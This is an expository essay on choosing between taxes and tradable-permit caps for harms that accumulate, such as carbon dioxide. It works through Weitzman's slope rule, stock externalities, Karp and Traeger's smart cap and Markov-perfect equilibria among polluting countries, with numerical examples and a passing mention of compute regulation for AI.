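# Price versus quantity regulation of an accumulating harm under strategic competition

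## Taxes, caps and harms that accumulate

A government has two market-based ways to reduce a harmful activity. It can charge for every unit, as a carbon tax does, and let firms decide how much to do at that price. Or it can limit the total, usually by issuing a fixed number of tradable permits, and let the market set their price. Economists call the charge a price instrument and the limit a quantity instrument. The choice between them matters mainly because the government must announce the tax or the cap before it knows what cutting back will cost.

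The standard analysis of taxes and caps assumes that one regulator faces many small firms and that the harm disappears when the activity stops. Climate change meets neither assumption. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for generations, and the important parties include large countries and fuel exporters, which can each anticipate how the others will respond to their actions. Artificial intelligence may raise the same problem if its dangers also build up over years while a few developers race each other.

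A tax or cap on AI would apply to compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their systems. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is better suited to regulation than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Inspectors can count the operations, and a chip's owner can stop others from using it. A handful of companies also dominate the key steps of chip production.

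### Why a tax and a cap come to the same thing under certainty

The reason to regulate is an externality, which Hsu's *Prices versus quantities* defines as an effect on someone else that the decision-maker does not consider. For example, a factory owner considers the cost of fuel and wages, but not the coughing that the factory's pollution causes among its neighbours.

Marginal abatement cost is what it costs firms to cut emissions by one more unit. It is low when firms emit freely, because they still have easy cuts to make, and it rises as they cut more. Marginal damage is the harm done by one more unit of emissions. Emissions are at the right level when the two are equal. If emissions are higher than that, a further cut would cost less than the harm it prevents, and if they are lower, firms are spending more on the last cut than it is worth.

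Suppose a group of factories emits E million tonnes a year of a gas that vanishes within the year. Cutting one more tonne costs them 24 − 2E dollars, and emitting one more tonne does 6 + E dollars of harm. Both equal 12 dollars when emissions are 6 million tonnes. If the regulator sets a tax of 12 dollars a tonne, the factories make every cut that costs less than 12 dollars and pay the tax on the remaining 6 million tonnes. If the regulator instead issues 6 million one-tonne permits, the factories bid against each other until a permit costs 12 dollars, so emissions and the price are the same as under the tax.

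According to Weitzman (2018), *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Arthur Pigou proposed the tax in 1920, John Dales proposed tradable permits in 1968, and W. David Montgomery proved in 1972 that for every tax there is a number of permits with the same effect. Under both instruments the market determines which firms cut, and Hsu points out that these are the firms that can do so most cheaply.

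### Weitzman's formula

A tax and a cap are no longer equivalent once costs are uncertain. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which does better in that case. In his model, the regulator sets either a price or a quantity and cannot change it for some time. The regulator knows how steeply abatement costs rise but can only estimate how high they are, while the firms know the true figure when they act.

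In a linear model, marginal abatement cost is m + u − fE and marginal damage is a + bE, with slopes of magnitude f and b. The regulator knows everything except u, a cost shock with mean zero and variance σ². It aims for E*, the level at which *expected* marginal abatement cost equals marginal damage.

Under a cap, emissions are E* whatever the shock u. Under a tax, firms cut emissions until their true marginal abatement cost equals the tax. They cut less if cutting costs more than expected, so emissions are E* + u/f.

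The comparison then comes down to what the extra u/f tonnes are worth. Each one saves the firms its abatement cost and does its damage. At E* the gap between the two is exactly u, and it shrinks by f + b with every further tonne. Adding up the gap over all u/f tonnes gives

u²/f − (f + b)u²/(2f²) = u²(f − b)/(2f²).

Since u² averages σ², the expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

**σ²(f − b)/(2f²).**

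The tax does better than the cap if the abatement cost curve is steeper than the damage curve, and worse if it is flatter. The ratio of the slopes, b/f, is therefore enough to choose between them, and the variance affects only how much better the right choice is.

In the factory example f is 2 and b is 1. Let the shock be plus or minus 2 dollars with equal chances, so that σ² is 4. The tax then has an expected advantage of 4 × 1/8 = 0.5, or half a million dollars a year. To see why, take a year when cutting costs 2 dollars a tonne more than expected. The ideal level of emissions is then 6⅔ million tonnes. The cap holds emissions at 6 million, which is two thirds of a million too few, while the tax lets them rise to 7 million, which is one third of a million too many. The loss grows with the square of the error, so the cap loses four times as much as the tax, about 0.67 million dollars against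 0.17 million.

Suppose the slopes are swapped, so that marginal abatement cost is 18 − E and marginal damage is 2E. The best tax is then 12 dollars and the best cap is 6 million tonnes. The formula gives 4 × (−1)/2 = −2, so the cap is better by 2 million dollars a year. In the same expensive year, the ideal emissions level is again 6⅔ million tonnes, but emissions under the tax now rise to 8 million.

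The swap flipped the sign and also made the difference between the two instruments four times as large, because f² is in the denominator. When abatement costs are nearly flat, a small error in the tax changes emissions by a large amount. For a given f, the tax's advantage is at most σ²/(2f), which it reaches when damage is perfectly flat, but its disadvantage grows without limit as the damage curve steepens. Weitzman suspected that planners unsure of the slopes would often prefer quantities for this reason, as a safer way to avoid a very bad mistake. His extreme example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft, which nobody would organise by setting a price for flights and waiting to see how many aircraft came.

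The financial crisis of 2008–09 was a cost shock of the opposite kind, making emissions cheap to cut. Emissions in the United States fell by 6.6 per cent, and Hsu records that permit prices in the cap-and-trade programme for power stations in the north-eastern states dropped by 30 per cent between the June and September auctions of 2009. Because emissions were already under the cap, firms had no reason to cut further while cutting was cheap, whereas a tax would still have given them a reason. Hsu grants that the argument reverses in a boom, when a cap forces larger cuts than a tax would.

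Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula because firms do not respond to it, so it affects the tax and the cap equally. The exception, which Weitzman put in a footnote, is when the shocks to cost and damage are positively correlated. The advantage of the tax then falls by their covariance divided by f. If damage tends to be high when cutting emissions is expensive, a tax lets emissions rise when they do more harm. Economists took more than forty years to see how much this case matters for harms that accumulate.

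*Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant* (Hoel and Karp, 2001) lists the formula's assumptions: linear marginal costs, uncertainty about their level but not their slope, and no link between shocks to cost and shocks to damage. The formula also assumes that the regulator cannot revise the policy at once. If the regulator could adjust policy to every piece of news and firms responded immediately, taxes and caps would again do equally well. The comparison also leaves out mixed policies, such as a fixed price with a floor and a ceiling on quantity, which must do at least as well as a pure tax or a pure cap because each of those is a special case of it.

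In the 1974 paper, Weitzman also found that a tax performs better relative to quotas as the number of firms with unrelated costs rises, because a single price leads the firms that can cut at the lowest cost to cut the most. This result is easy to misapply because his quantity instrument is a separate quota for each firm. If firms can trade their quotas in a competitive market, they all face one permit price and the cap gets the same benefit. A market with only a few traders may not be competitive, so the tax may keep its advantage there.

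### Harms that build up

The gas in the example vanished within the year. That made it a flow harm, one that depends only on current activity. A stock externality depends on an accumulated total. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, count greenhouse gases, hazardous waste, pesticides in groundwater and the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer among the examples. They describe the build-up with one equation:

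new stock = (1 − δ) × old stock + new emissions.

Here δ is the share of the stock that disappears each year. If δ is 1, nothing carries over to the next year, so the harm is a flow, and if δ is 0, the whole stock remains forever.

A tonne of an accumulating pollutant does harm in the year it is emitted, and whatever remains of it does harm in every later year. Its marginal damage is the discounted sum of this harm. Suppose a tonne does 1 dollar of harm for each year it stays in the air, 1 per cent of the stock disappears annually, and the discount rate is 3 per cent. The marginal damage is then 1.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 25.75 dollars, so a tax that covered only the first year's harm would be far too low.

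The marginal damage from a stock is therefore much higher than one year's harm suggests, but it barely rises with a single year's emissions, and that slope determines the choice between a tax and a cap. Suppose the factories' gas is long-lived and 600 million tonnes of it are already in the air. Each year 1 per cent disappears and the factories add 6 million tonnes, so the stock stays at 600 million. If a cost shock raises emissions to 7 million tonnes, the stock grows to 601 million. Emissions have risen by a sixth, but the stock has risen by only a sixth of one per cent. When the gas was a flow harm, the extra million tonnes raised marginal damage from 12 dollars to 13. Added to a stock of 600 million, it has almost no effect on marginal damage, so the marginal damage curve is nearly flat across any range of emissions that one year could produce.

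Weitzman made the same point about carbon dioxide, that the world's emissions over a regulatory period of five or ten years are a tiny fraction of the stock that does the harm. By the slope rule this favours a tax, and for a long time most economists who studied climate policy accepted that conclusion. Newell and Pizer add a condition. When the stock is large and the annual flow is small, the damage curve either looks flat or lies so high that the right policy is to stop emitting almost entirely. The curve could also be steep if harm jumps beyond some threshold. In *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, Karp and Traeger (2018) accept that the curve is flat but show that a cap can still be better than a tax, because a lasting change in abatement costs also shifts the damage curve.

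### When the parties expect each other to react

The analysis so far leaves out strategic behavior. Hoel and Karp explain that this is justified when firms are small, because a single firm's emissions have no appreciable effect on the total. The firm therefore cannot influence future policy and does best to treat each year's tax or permit price as given. A country that emits a tenth of the world's carbon dioxide, or an oil cartel, can affect the total and therefore future policy.

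*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) models several jurisdictions that harm one another and choose their instruments strategically. The slope rule still holds as long as their uncertainties are independent: each jurisdiction does best to compare the slopes of its own marginal cost and marginal benefit curves. An accumulating harm gives jurisdictions another way to influence one another, though, because what one emits today changes the conditions under which all of them choose later.

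Game theorists describe those conditions with a *state*, a number or short list of numbers that summarizes everything about the past that still affects the players' options and payoffs. In a simple climate model, the state is the amount of carbon in the air. A *strategy* is a complete rule for what a player will do, including in situations that may never come up.

An open-loop policy is a timetable that a player sets at the start for all later dates, such as a carbon tax for every year to 2050. Once chosen, it is "written in stone", in Hoel and Karp's phrase. A feedback policy changes as new information arrives. Karp and Traeger think that only feedback policies are realistic for climate, since today's government cannot make its successors ignore what they learn. For a single decision-maker who faces no surprises, both kinds of policy lead to the same outcome, because the plan that was best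 at the start is still best at later dates. In *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, de Zeeuw (2024) stresses that two or more players reach a different outcome if each can respond to the current state, even without surprises.

A Markov strategy is a rule that makes a player's action depend only on the current state, not on how that state arose or who is to blame for it. A Markov-perfect equilibrium is a set of such rules, one for each player, in which nobody gains by deviating from their rule in any state the game can reach. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defends the concept as the simplest behaviour that is still rational and as the fullest expression of the principle that "bygones are bygones".

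It has a cost, which a small game from de Zeeuw brings out. Two players, A and B, each choose 0 or 1, and then choose again. Their first choices determine the state, and the state determines what the second choices cost them. If both expect the second round to go the way self-interest dictates in whatever state they reach, the first round comes down to this table of total costs, with A's cost written first:

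| | B chooses 0 | B chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 0** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **A chooses 1** | 3, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both players would prefer the bottom-left cell, where A's cost is 3 and B's is 2, to the top-right cell, where each has a cost of 4. But if B chooses 0, A does better by switching to 0 as well, which cuts A's cost to 2 and raises B's to 5. B anticipates this and chooses 1, so the Markov-perfect outcome is the top-right cell.

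Now suppose both players fix their two choices in advance, and B commits to 0 in both rounds whatever A does. Switching no longer benefits A, because A gained only from how B would have adjusted in the second round. Without that adjustment, switching would leave A with a cost of at least 4. So A doesn't switch, and the costs are 3 for A and 2 for B. Both players are better off because B gave up the freedom to respond.

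Governments can rarely commit themselves in this way. If everyone can observe the stock, it is hard to believe that a country will stick to a timetable that no longer serves it. De Zeeuw acknowledges that open-loop plans remain relevant where monitoring the state and revising the plan is expensive. For a harm that governments will manage for decades, the Markov-perfect equilibrium seems the more natural default.

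It is still a strong assumption. The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected that a player in such an equilibrium learns nothing from the other's conduct. In bargaining, if one side's rule is to ask for half, the other still expects it to ask for half after seventeen rounds in which it asked for 60 per cent. Maskin and Tirole reply that the example involves players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that such games need a version of the concept in which beliefs change. That answers the example, but it means the basic version suits players who know each other's interests fairly well.

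Markov-perfect equilibrium also does not always single out one outcome. *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2026) finds many equilibria in a standard model of countries that emit carbon, and some of these equilibria are far better for everyone than others.

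## One regulator and many firms: carbon dioxide

A national carbon tax or cap covers thousands of firms, nearly all of them too small to act strategically. The regulator's only problem is then its uncertainty about abatement costs. Early models of this problem favoured a tax, and the newer argument for a cap depends on how long changes in those costs last.

### Why the early work favoured a tax

Hoel and Karp extended Weitzman's comparison to a stock under the simplest assumption, that shocks to abatement costs are independent from one period to the next. In their model, a higher discount rate and faster decay of the stock both favor the tax, because they reduce the later harm from the extra tonnes that firms emit in a year when abatement is expensive. More frequent adjustment by the regulator or the firms also favors the tax. For greenhouse gases, the tax was much better than a quota. Hoel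 and Karp (2001) found in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty* that it would still be better if the largest available estimate of the slope ratio were a thousand times too low.

The second paper tests whether the result holds when the regulator is unsure how steeply abatement costs rise as well as how high they are. Its model starts with 800 billion tonnes of carbon in the air and emissions of 6 billion tonnes a year, with a decay rate of 0.5 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent. Halving emissions costs 1 per cent of world output. If doubling the stock also costs 1 per cent of world output a year, the tax is worth about 450 billion dollars more than the quota in present value, or about 13 billion a year.

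Hoel and Karp then raised the damage from doubling the stock to 30 per cent of world output, which they call extremely high. A quota then does better than a tax once the stock passes about 1,350 billion tonnes. But with damage that severe, the best policy under either instrument would hold the stock below 915 billion tonnes, so it would never reach the level at which the regulator should switch to a quota.

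Both papers assume that cost shocks vanish after one period. Newell and Pizer let them persist, so that four fifths of this year's shock carries over to the next. With f and b again for the slopes of marginal abatement cost and of one year's marginal damage, the expected advantage of the tax in a given year becomes

σ²(f − b × P × C)/(2f²).

This is Weitzman's formula with two multipliers on the damage slope. P allows for the years over which an extra tonne goes on doing harm:

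P = (1 + r)/[(1 + r) − (1 + g)(1 − δ)²],

where r is the discount rate, g is the rate at which the damage curve steepens and δ is the decay rate. C allows for shocks that persist. Under a tax, a run of expensive years pushes the stock up year after year, and the errors add up where independent shocks would tend to cancel. For a flow harm P and C are both 1, which gives back the original formula.

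With a discount rate of 5 per cent, decay of 0.83 per cent and growth of 2.5 per cent, P is about 25, but Newell and Pizer estimate b/f at only about five millionths. In the first year C is 1, because there are no earlier shocks to build on, and the damage curve would have to be 7,300 times steeper for a cap to do as well as a tax. A one-year tax is worth 520 million dollars more than a cap, and its total net benefit is over three times the cap's. If the policy lasts forty years, the tax's advantage grows to 35 billion dollars, but the damage curve would have to be only 360 times steeper for the cap to match it. Abatement gets cheaper over those decades while damage grows, so Newell and Pizer expected that caps would eventually become the better instrument.

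They also used the model to argue against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries to cut forecast global emissions by about 5 per cent. In the model, no belief about the damage justifies both quantity limits and so small a cut, because a damage curve steep enough to favour quantity limits also calls for much deeper cuts.

### Pizer's simulation

These formulas hold only for straight-line curves and small shocks. Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, instead simulated a world economy in which emissions accumulate, temperature rises, and warming reduces output by an amount that grows with the square of that rise. Pizer drew 8,000 possible futures at random, with different rates of growth, abatement costs and climate responses, and searched for the tax path and the permit path that gave the best average result.

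The best tax starts at about 7 dollars a tonne of carbon in 2010 and then rises. Its expected gain over doing nothing is 337 billion dollars, in 1989 dollars, compared with 69 billion for the best permit policy. The permit limit starts at 13 billion tonnes a year, far above the 8.5 billion that the world emitted in 1990, and is so loose that emissions would stay below it anyway in more than three quarters of the futures.

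The cap is loose because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. A strict limit does little harm if growth is slow but becomes extremely expensive if growth is fast, and those few fast-growth cases largely determine the average loss. Holding emissions at the 1990 level from 2010 onwards produces an expected loss of 3.4 trillion dollars. If the government also sells unlimited extra permits at 20 dollars a tonne, the same target yields a gain of 272 billion. Selling them at 100 dollars a tonne still cuts the loss to less than a tenth, even though emitters would rarely pay that price in the early years. The best combination of permits and a fixed selling price gains only about 2 billion dollars more than the best tax.

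A large part of the five-to-one ratio therefore reflects the risk of a rigid cap during an economic boom. A government could reduce that risk by tying the cap to economic growth, which Pizer's permit policy does not do.

In Pizer's simulation of a policy for 2010 alone, the tax gained about eight times as much as the cap, but over the whole period the ratio fell to five. Pizer's explanation was that when future emissions are low, targets are cheaper to meet and the stock is smaller, so abatement cost and damage are low together. Pizer judged this effect, which favors the cap, to be real but small.

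### A lasting shock moves both curves

Karp and Traeger turned that side remark into a new criterion. Suppose somebody invents an unexpectedly good battery. Cutting emissions becomes cheaper this year and stays cheaper, so emissions will be lower for decades and the future stock will be smaller. Because marginal damage rises with the stock, a tonne emitted today will do less harm than it would have without the battery. The invention therefore lowers the marginal abatement cost curve and, to a lesser extent, the marginal damage curve, while disappointing results in battery research raise both.

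This correlation arises because both the pollutant and the technology last, and it vanishes if either does not.

To see what it does to the choice of instrument, take the linear model of the previous section and let a cost shock of u dollars shift the marginal damage curve by φu, where φ is the intercept ratio. Marginal abatement cost is m + u − fE and marginal damage is a + φu + bE. Let x be the change in emissions that would be ideal after the shock. The two curves met before the shock, so they meet again when the changes in them are equal:

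u − fx = φu + bx, which gives x = u(1 − φ)/(f + b).

Per dollar of shock, the ideal response is therefore (1 − φ)/(f + b). Under a tax the response is 1/f, as in Weitzman's model, and under a cap it is 0. The instrument whose response is closer to the ideal wins. Since the ideal always lies below 1/f, the tax is closer only if the ideal response is more than half of 1/f:

(1 − φ)/(f + b) > 1/(2f).

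Multiplying out gives 2(1 − φ) > 1 + b/f, or

**b/f < 1 − 2φ.**

When φ is zero, this condition is Weitzman's rule. The covariance correction in his footnote gives the same condition. The covariance between the two shocks is φσ², and subtracting φσ²/f from the advantage of the tax gives an expression that is positive exactly when b/f is below 1 − 2φ.

Suppose f is 2 and b is 0.4, so b/f is 0.2, and abatement costs 2 dollars a tonne more than expected. Emissions rise by 1 million tonnes under the tax and not at all under the cap. If φ is zero, the ideal rise is 0.83 million tonnes and the tax is much better. If φ is 0.4, the ideal rise is 0.5 million tonnes, halfway between the two outcomes, and the instruments are equally good. If φ is 0.6, the ideal rise is 0.33 million tonnes and the cap is better, even though the damage curve is only a fifth as steep as the cost curve.

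A damage curve this flat can shift so much because its slope measures only the effect of one year's emissions, while an invention changes emissions in every later year as well. The change in the stock adds up over decades, and φ measures the effect of the whole accumulated change on the harm from a tonne today. If marginal damage did not rise with the stock, φ would be zero and the tax would always be the better policy.

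### Slow adoption and the numbers for carbon

New technology spreads slowly, which strengthens the argument for a cap. Suppose a quarter of firms adopt the new battery during the current policy period and the rest adopt it later. This period's abatement cost falls by only a quarter of the eventual amount, while the damage curve already reflects the full fall in future emissions. Since φ is the shift in damage per unit of shift in *current* cost, it is four times as large as it would be if all firms adopted at once.

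Karp and Traeger calibrate their model with a policy period of five years, a discount rate of 1.5 per cent and permanent changes in technology. Warming depends on cumulative emissions, with no decay, because in climate models the slow removal of carbon from the air and the delay in warming roughly cancel out. In the baseline, damage is about 1 per cent of world output at 2 degrees of warming. One variant raises the warming that each tonne causes. Another makes the damage curve steeper, with no damage at 1 degree and a loss of 5 per cent of output at 3 degrees.

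| Scenario | φ if all firms adopt within five years | Cap wins if the share adopting within five years is below |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 30% |
| More warming per tonne | 0.26 | 53% |
| Steeper damage | 0.38 | 80% |
| Both | 0.52 | any share |

The slope ratio is between 1 and 2 per cent, so it hardly affects the baseline result. A cap does better than a price when φ exceeds roughly one half. If the discount rate is 0.5 per cent instead of 1.5, a cap does better in all four scenarios, however fast firms adopt.

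Karp and Traeger estimate, from a regression of carbon emissions on green patents, that about 30 per cent of an innovation's effect arrives within five years. At that rate of adoption, the baseline is almost exactly at the point of indifference between a tax and a cap. In *Smart Cap*, Karp and Traeger (2025) describe a similar figure as an "estimate (or guesstimate)" and add that firms may adopt unpatented improvements faster. I would not base the choice of policy on the 30 per cent figure, and the range in the table shows that the choice also depends heavily on the damage estimate.

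### What the disagreement turns on

The new criterion does not by itself overturn the early results. Leaving growth aside, putting Newell and Pizer's slopes, decay rate and discount rate into Karp and Traeger's formula gives a φ below 0.01, even if changes in cost are permanent and only a quarter of firms adopt at once, so a tax remains as clearly preferable as before. Karp and Traeger's own calibration has a damage curve about ten times steeper relative to the cost curve, a stock that never decays, and a discount rate less than a third as high. Someone who accepts their argument but uses a 5 per cent discount rate can therefore still favour a tax.

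There is also a dispute about which shocks matter when comparing a tax with a cap. A regulator can build public news into either one, so only what firms know privately makes the two perform differently. Abatement costs change in lasting ways, but Hoel and Karp point out that much of this change may be public knowledge, and they see no compelling reason to think that firms' private knowledge is correlated from one period to the next. Karp and Traeger agree about public news, and they set business cycles aside because a government can tie its carbon policy to economic indicators. They argue that innovations are different because firms often know about them first and a regulator can hardly write them into a rule.

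This answer is reasonable for a government that indexes its policy. If a government does not, booms and recessions also add to the uncertainty. They fade within a few years, which lowers φ and strengthens the case for a tax.

Karp and Traeger found no usable estimate of the variance of the cost shock, so they can say which instrument does better in each scenario, and by what ratio, but not by how many dollars.

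### Fixed plans, revised plans and investment

In Newell and Pizer's model the policy is open-loop, and persistent shocks favour a cap because nobody corrects the errors that accumulate in the stock under a tax. A regulator with a feedback policy corrects them by inferring the shock from firms' emissions under the tax and setting the next tax accordingly. Karp and Traeger report a consensus in the literature that moving from an open-loop to a feedback policy favours taxes, as does shortening the time between revisions.

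Larry Karp and Jiangfeng Zhang compared the two kinds of policy in 2005 and found that persistent shocks favour quotas under feedback as well. Karp and Traeger, who report the result, say that the 2005 paper did not explain it. The intercept ratio explains it. Although the regulator can correct last period's mistake, good news about technology still means lower emissions in future and less harm from a tonne emitted today.

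A regulator can learn as much from a cap as from a tax if firms trade permits, because it can infer the shock to their costs from the permit price. If firms hold fixed quotas that they cannot sell, the regulator learns nothing about their costs. Hoel and Karp think this disadvantage could outweigh everything else.

The choice of instrument also affects how much firms invest in lowering their later abatement costs. If firms are small and the regulator resets the policy each period, a binding cap leads each firm to invest as much as a planner with the same information would choose. This is because one firm's investment does not change total emissions under the cap, so the firm saves the same amount as society.

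Under a tax, investment also reduces emissions. The firm saves the tax on each tonne prevented, while society avoids the marginal damage, and the tax differs from the marginal damage whenever costs turn out higher or lower than expected. If investment prevents more tonnes in some conditions than in others, these differences need not average out, and firms in general invest the wrong amount. In the linear models behind all the formulas above, investment prevents the same number of tonnes whatever the shock, so the differences cancel and both instruments are efficient. In numerical results for that case, the tax even has some advantages. A cap therefore has an investment advantage in theory, but the size of that advantage depends on how far real cost curves depart from straight lines.

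### Permits that change in value

A regulator can also choose a response other than 1/f or 0. Under the "smart cap" that Karp and Traeger propose, the regulator issues a fixed number of certificates, but the number of tonnes each one covers depends on its market price. The regulator publishes the conversion rule before trading starts. If abatement turns out to be expensive, firms bid up the price of certificates, each certificate covers more tonnes, and the cap expands without any further decision by the regulator.

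For a flow harm the rule is easy to write down. Let Q be the number of certificates, p the price of one and q the tonnes it covers. Emitting a tonne then costs p/q, and total emissions are Qq. The regulator wants the cost of a tonne to equal marginal damage, so it chooses q to satisfy p/q = a + bQq. Traeger and Karp (2021), in *Smart Cap*, an earlier draft of the paper, give the solution:

q = [−a + √(a² + 4Qbp)]/(2Qb).

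In the factory example from the previous section, a is 6, b is 1 and Q is 6 million. In a normal year a certificate costs 12 dollars and covers one tonne. When abatement costs 2 dollars a tonne more than expected, the certificate price rises to about 14.07 dollars and each certificate covers 1.11 tonnes. Emissions are then 6⅔ million tonnes, the ideal level that both the plain tax and the plain cap missed. The regulator needs to know the damage curve, but not the firms' costs.

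With a lasting shock to a stock harm, the rule has to let emissions respond less. Between one ideal point and another, the price of a tonne should change by (b + φf)/(1 − φ) for each extra unit of emissions. If f is 2, b is 0.4 and φ is 0.4, the price changes by 2 dollars for each extra million tonnes, which is five times b, the slope of the damage curve. When φ reaches 1, the ideal level of emissions does not move, so an ordinary cap is perfect.

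Beyond that point the rule reverses, and good news about technology should lower the price and raise today's emissions, because so much cheap abatement will be available later. In the scenario with steeper damage, this happens when firms adopt less than about 40 per cent of an innovation within five years.

A smart cap also leads firms to invest the right amount, since they expect to pay the correct price per tonne in every state of the world. But the regulator needs a conversion rule, and for carbon dioxide that rule depends on how long innovations last and how fast they spread. These are the same uncertain numbers that make it hard to choose between a tax and a cap. Existing systems are cruder. California sets a floor and a ceiling for its permit price, and the European Union has a reserve that withdraws surplus permits from its carbon market.

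### When the regulator cannot trust its probabilities

So far, the regulator has maximised an average, which requires it to know how likely each outcome is. *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* (Kang, 2026) studies a regulator that chooses the policy with the best worst case. The model is static and has no stock. People differ in how much of a good they want and in how much harm each unit they use does. The regulator knows the pattern of demand and the average harm per unit, but not who causes the harm, and it can set any price schedule.

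The best policy is a ceiling on each person's use, with no tax below it. Suppose three people use 10, 5 and 1 units, and the harm per unit averages 2 dollars across the three. In the worst case, the heaviest user causes all the harm, at 6 dollars a unit, for a total of 60 dollars. A tax that makes everyone use one unit less reduces this total to 54 dollars. A ceiling of 8 units reduces it to 48 dollars and doesn't affect the two lighter users. Cutting their use would make them worse off without reducing the worst-case harm.

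The result changes if the regulator knows that heavier users tend to do less harm per unit. The worst case is then that everyone's units are equally harmful, and the best policy is a uniform tax equal to the average harm.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so this theorem has little bearing on carbon. Kang's extension to Weitzman's problem, where the regulator is unsure about the cost and benefit curves themselves, is more relevant. There, too, the worst-case criterion favours a quantity control, even over elaborate price schedules. This supports Weitzman's suspicion that planners who are unsure of the slopes would prefer quantities. But the criterion leaves out whatever the regulator knows about probabilities, and Pizer's simulation shows how expensive a strict cap can be when the economy grows faster than expected.

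## Countries that pollute a shared stock

A government can choose the right tax or cap for its own firms and still leave the climate in a bad state, because most of the harm from its emissions falls on other countries, whose emissions cause most of the harm it suffers. Because the stock of pollution lasts, one country's emissions today also change how much the others will want to emit in twenty years.

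*International Pollution Control* (Dockner and Long, 1991) provides the standard model of this problem. The model has no uncertainty, so a tax and a cap are equivalent and each country simply chooses its emissions.

### Solving the game

Each of n identical countries gains ae − e²/2 a year from its emissions e and loses cS²/2 a year from the stock S. A share k of the stock decays each year, so the stock grows by total emissions minus kS. Every country discounts the future at rate r.

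The benefit of one more unit of emissions is a − e, so a country that ignores the damage emits a. Take two countries with a = 1, c = 0.01, k = 0.1 and r = 0.05. If both ignore the damage, together they emit 2 units a year, and the stock grows to 20, where decay removes 2 units a year. Each country then suffers damage of 2 a year, four times what it gains from emitting.

Now let each country take the damage to itself into account. Write V(S) for the present value of everything a country will gain and lose from now on if the stock is S, and E(S) for the rule that each of the other countries follows. The country's best choice satisfies the Bellman equation:

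rV(S) = max over e of { ae − e²/2 − cS²/2 + V′(S)[e + (n − 1)E(S) − kS] }.

The left side is a year's interest on V. The right side is this year's net benefit plus the change in V as the stock changes. V′(S) is negative, and its size is the country's loss over the whole future from one more unit of stock. The best choice is e = a + V′(S), so the country emits until the benefit of another unit of emissions equals that loss.

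Because the benefits and the damage are quadratic, it is natural to guess that V is quadratic too:

V(S) = −αS²/2 − βS − μ.

Then V′(S) = −β − αS, and every country follows the linear rule E(S) = a − β − αS. Putting this rule back into the Bellman equation leaves a quadratic in S on each side. The two sides must agree at every stock, so their coefficients must match. The S² terms give

(2n − 1)α² + (2k + r)α − c = 0,

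and the S terms give

β = naα/[r + k + (2n − 1)α].

The equation for α has one positive and one negative root. Dockner and Long use the positive root because the stock would not converge to a steady state with the negative one.

In the example, 3α² + 0.25α − 0.01 = 0, so α is 0.0295 and β is 0.248. Each country emits 0.752 − 0.0295S. The stock stops growing at 9.46, where the two countries' combined emissions equal decay.

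These rules form a Markov-perfect equilibrium, because the Bellman equation holds at every stock and neither country can therefore gain by deviating.

### Why reacting to the stock makes matters worse

Two other outcomes help to explain the figure of 9.46. If the countries cooperate, they count the damage to all of them. An extra unit of stock does cS of damage a year to each country, and with discounting and decay the present value of that damage is cS/(r + k) once the stock has settled. Cooperating countries therefore set a − e equal to ncS/(r + k). Their combined emissions must also equal decay, which gives a long-run stock of

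S = na(r + k)/[k(r + k) + n²c].

In the example this is 5.45.

In the open-loop equilibrium, each country takes the others' timetables as fixed and counts only the damage to itself, so n² in the formula becomes n and the stock rises to 8.57. Long (1992), in *Pollution Control*, showed that two governments playing this way pollute more than they would if they cooperated.

With feedback the stock is higher still, at 9.46, because each country emits more when it expects the other to cut back as the stock grows. If one country emits an extra unit, decay removes 10 per cent of it a year and the neighbour's cuts offset about another 3 per cent. The long-run cost of a unit of stock to the country that emits it is therefore cS/[r + k + (n − 1)α] instead of cS/(r + k), or about 16 per cent less at any given stock. Jaakkola and Wagener describe this as a change in the country's effective discount factor,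 since the neighbour's expected cuts work like faster discounting of the damage.

| | Long-run stock | Long-run emissions per country | Value to each country, starting from a stock of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore the damage | 20 | 1 | −11.3 |
| Linear Markov-perfect equilibrium | 9.46 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 8.57 | 0.43 | 2.5 |
| Cooperation | 5.45 | 0.27 | 3.3 |

Countries achieve most of the possible gain when each acts in its own interest. Feedback accounts for about two fifths of the loss that remains in the linear equilibrium.

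### Equilibria close to cooperation

The quadratic guess finds one equilibrium, but there are others. Differentiating the Bellman equation gives an equation for the slope of the emissions rule:

E′(S) = [(r + k)(E − a) + cS]/[(2n − 1)E − (n − 1)a − kS].

Many curves satisfy this equation, and each is a candidate for an equilibrium rule. Dockner and Long showed that with two countries these curves can lead to any long-run stock from 2a/k, where both ignore the damage, down to

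2a(k + 2r)/[k(k + 2r) + 4c].

The lowest stock that countries can reach with non-linear rules equals the stock that cooperating countries would choose if their discount rate were twice as high. In the example, it is 6.67 at a discount rate of 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, it falls to 4.62, close to the cooperative stock of 4.31, while the linear equilibrium still leads to a stock of 8.32. A lower discount rate therefore brings countries close to the cooperative stock only if they follow non-linear rules.

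These rules work by reversing the neighbour's reaction. Near a stock of 6.67, the non-linear rule makes emissions rise with the stock, so a country expects that if it emits an extra unit, its neighbour will emit more too. The country would then bear more than the direct damage from that unit, which gives it a reason to hold back.

But the rule also has to make sense at other stocks. Along the curve through 6.67, emissions fall to zero as the stock drops to about 2.6, and they stay at zero for lower stocks. A little pollution does almost no harm when the air is nearly clean, so a country would gain by breaking the rule there. Dockner and Long dealt with this by defining each rule only over a limited range of stocks. Rubio and Casino (2002), in *A note on cooperative versus non-cooperative strategies in international pollution control*, found that with this restriction, Dockner and Long's efficiency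 result requires the initial stock to be above the efficient level, so that the countries are reducing pollution that has already built up.

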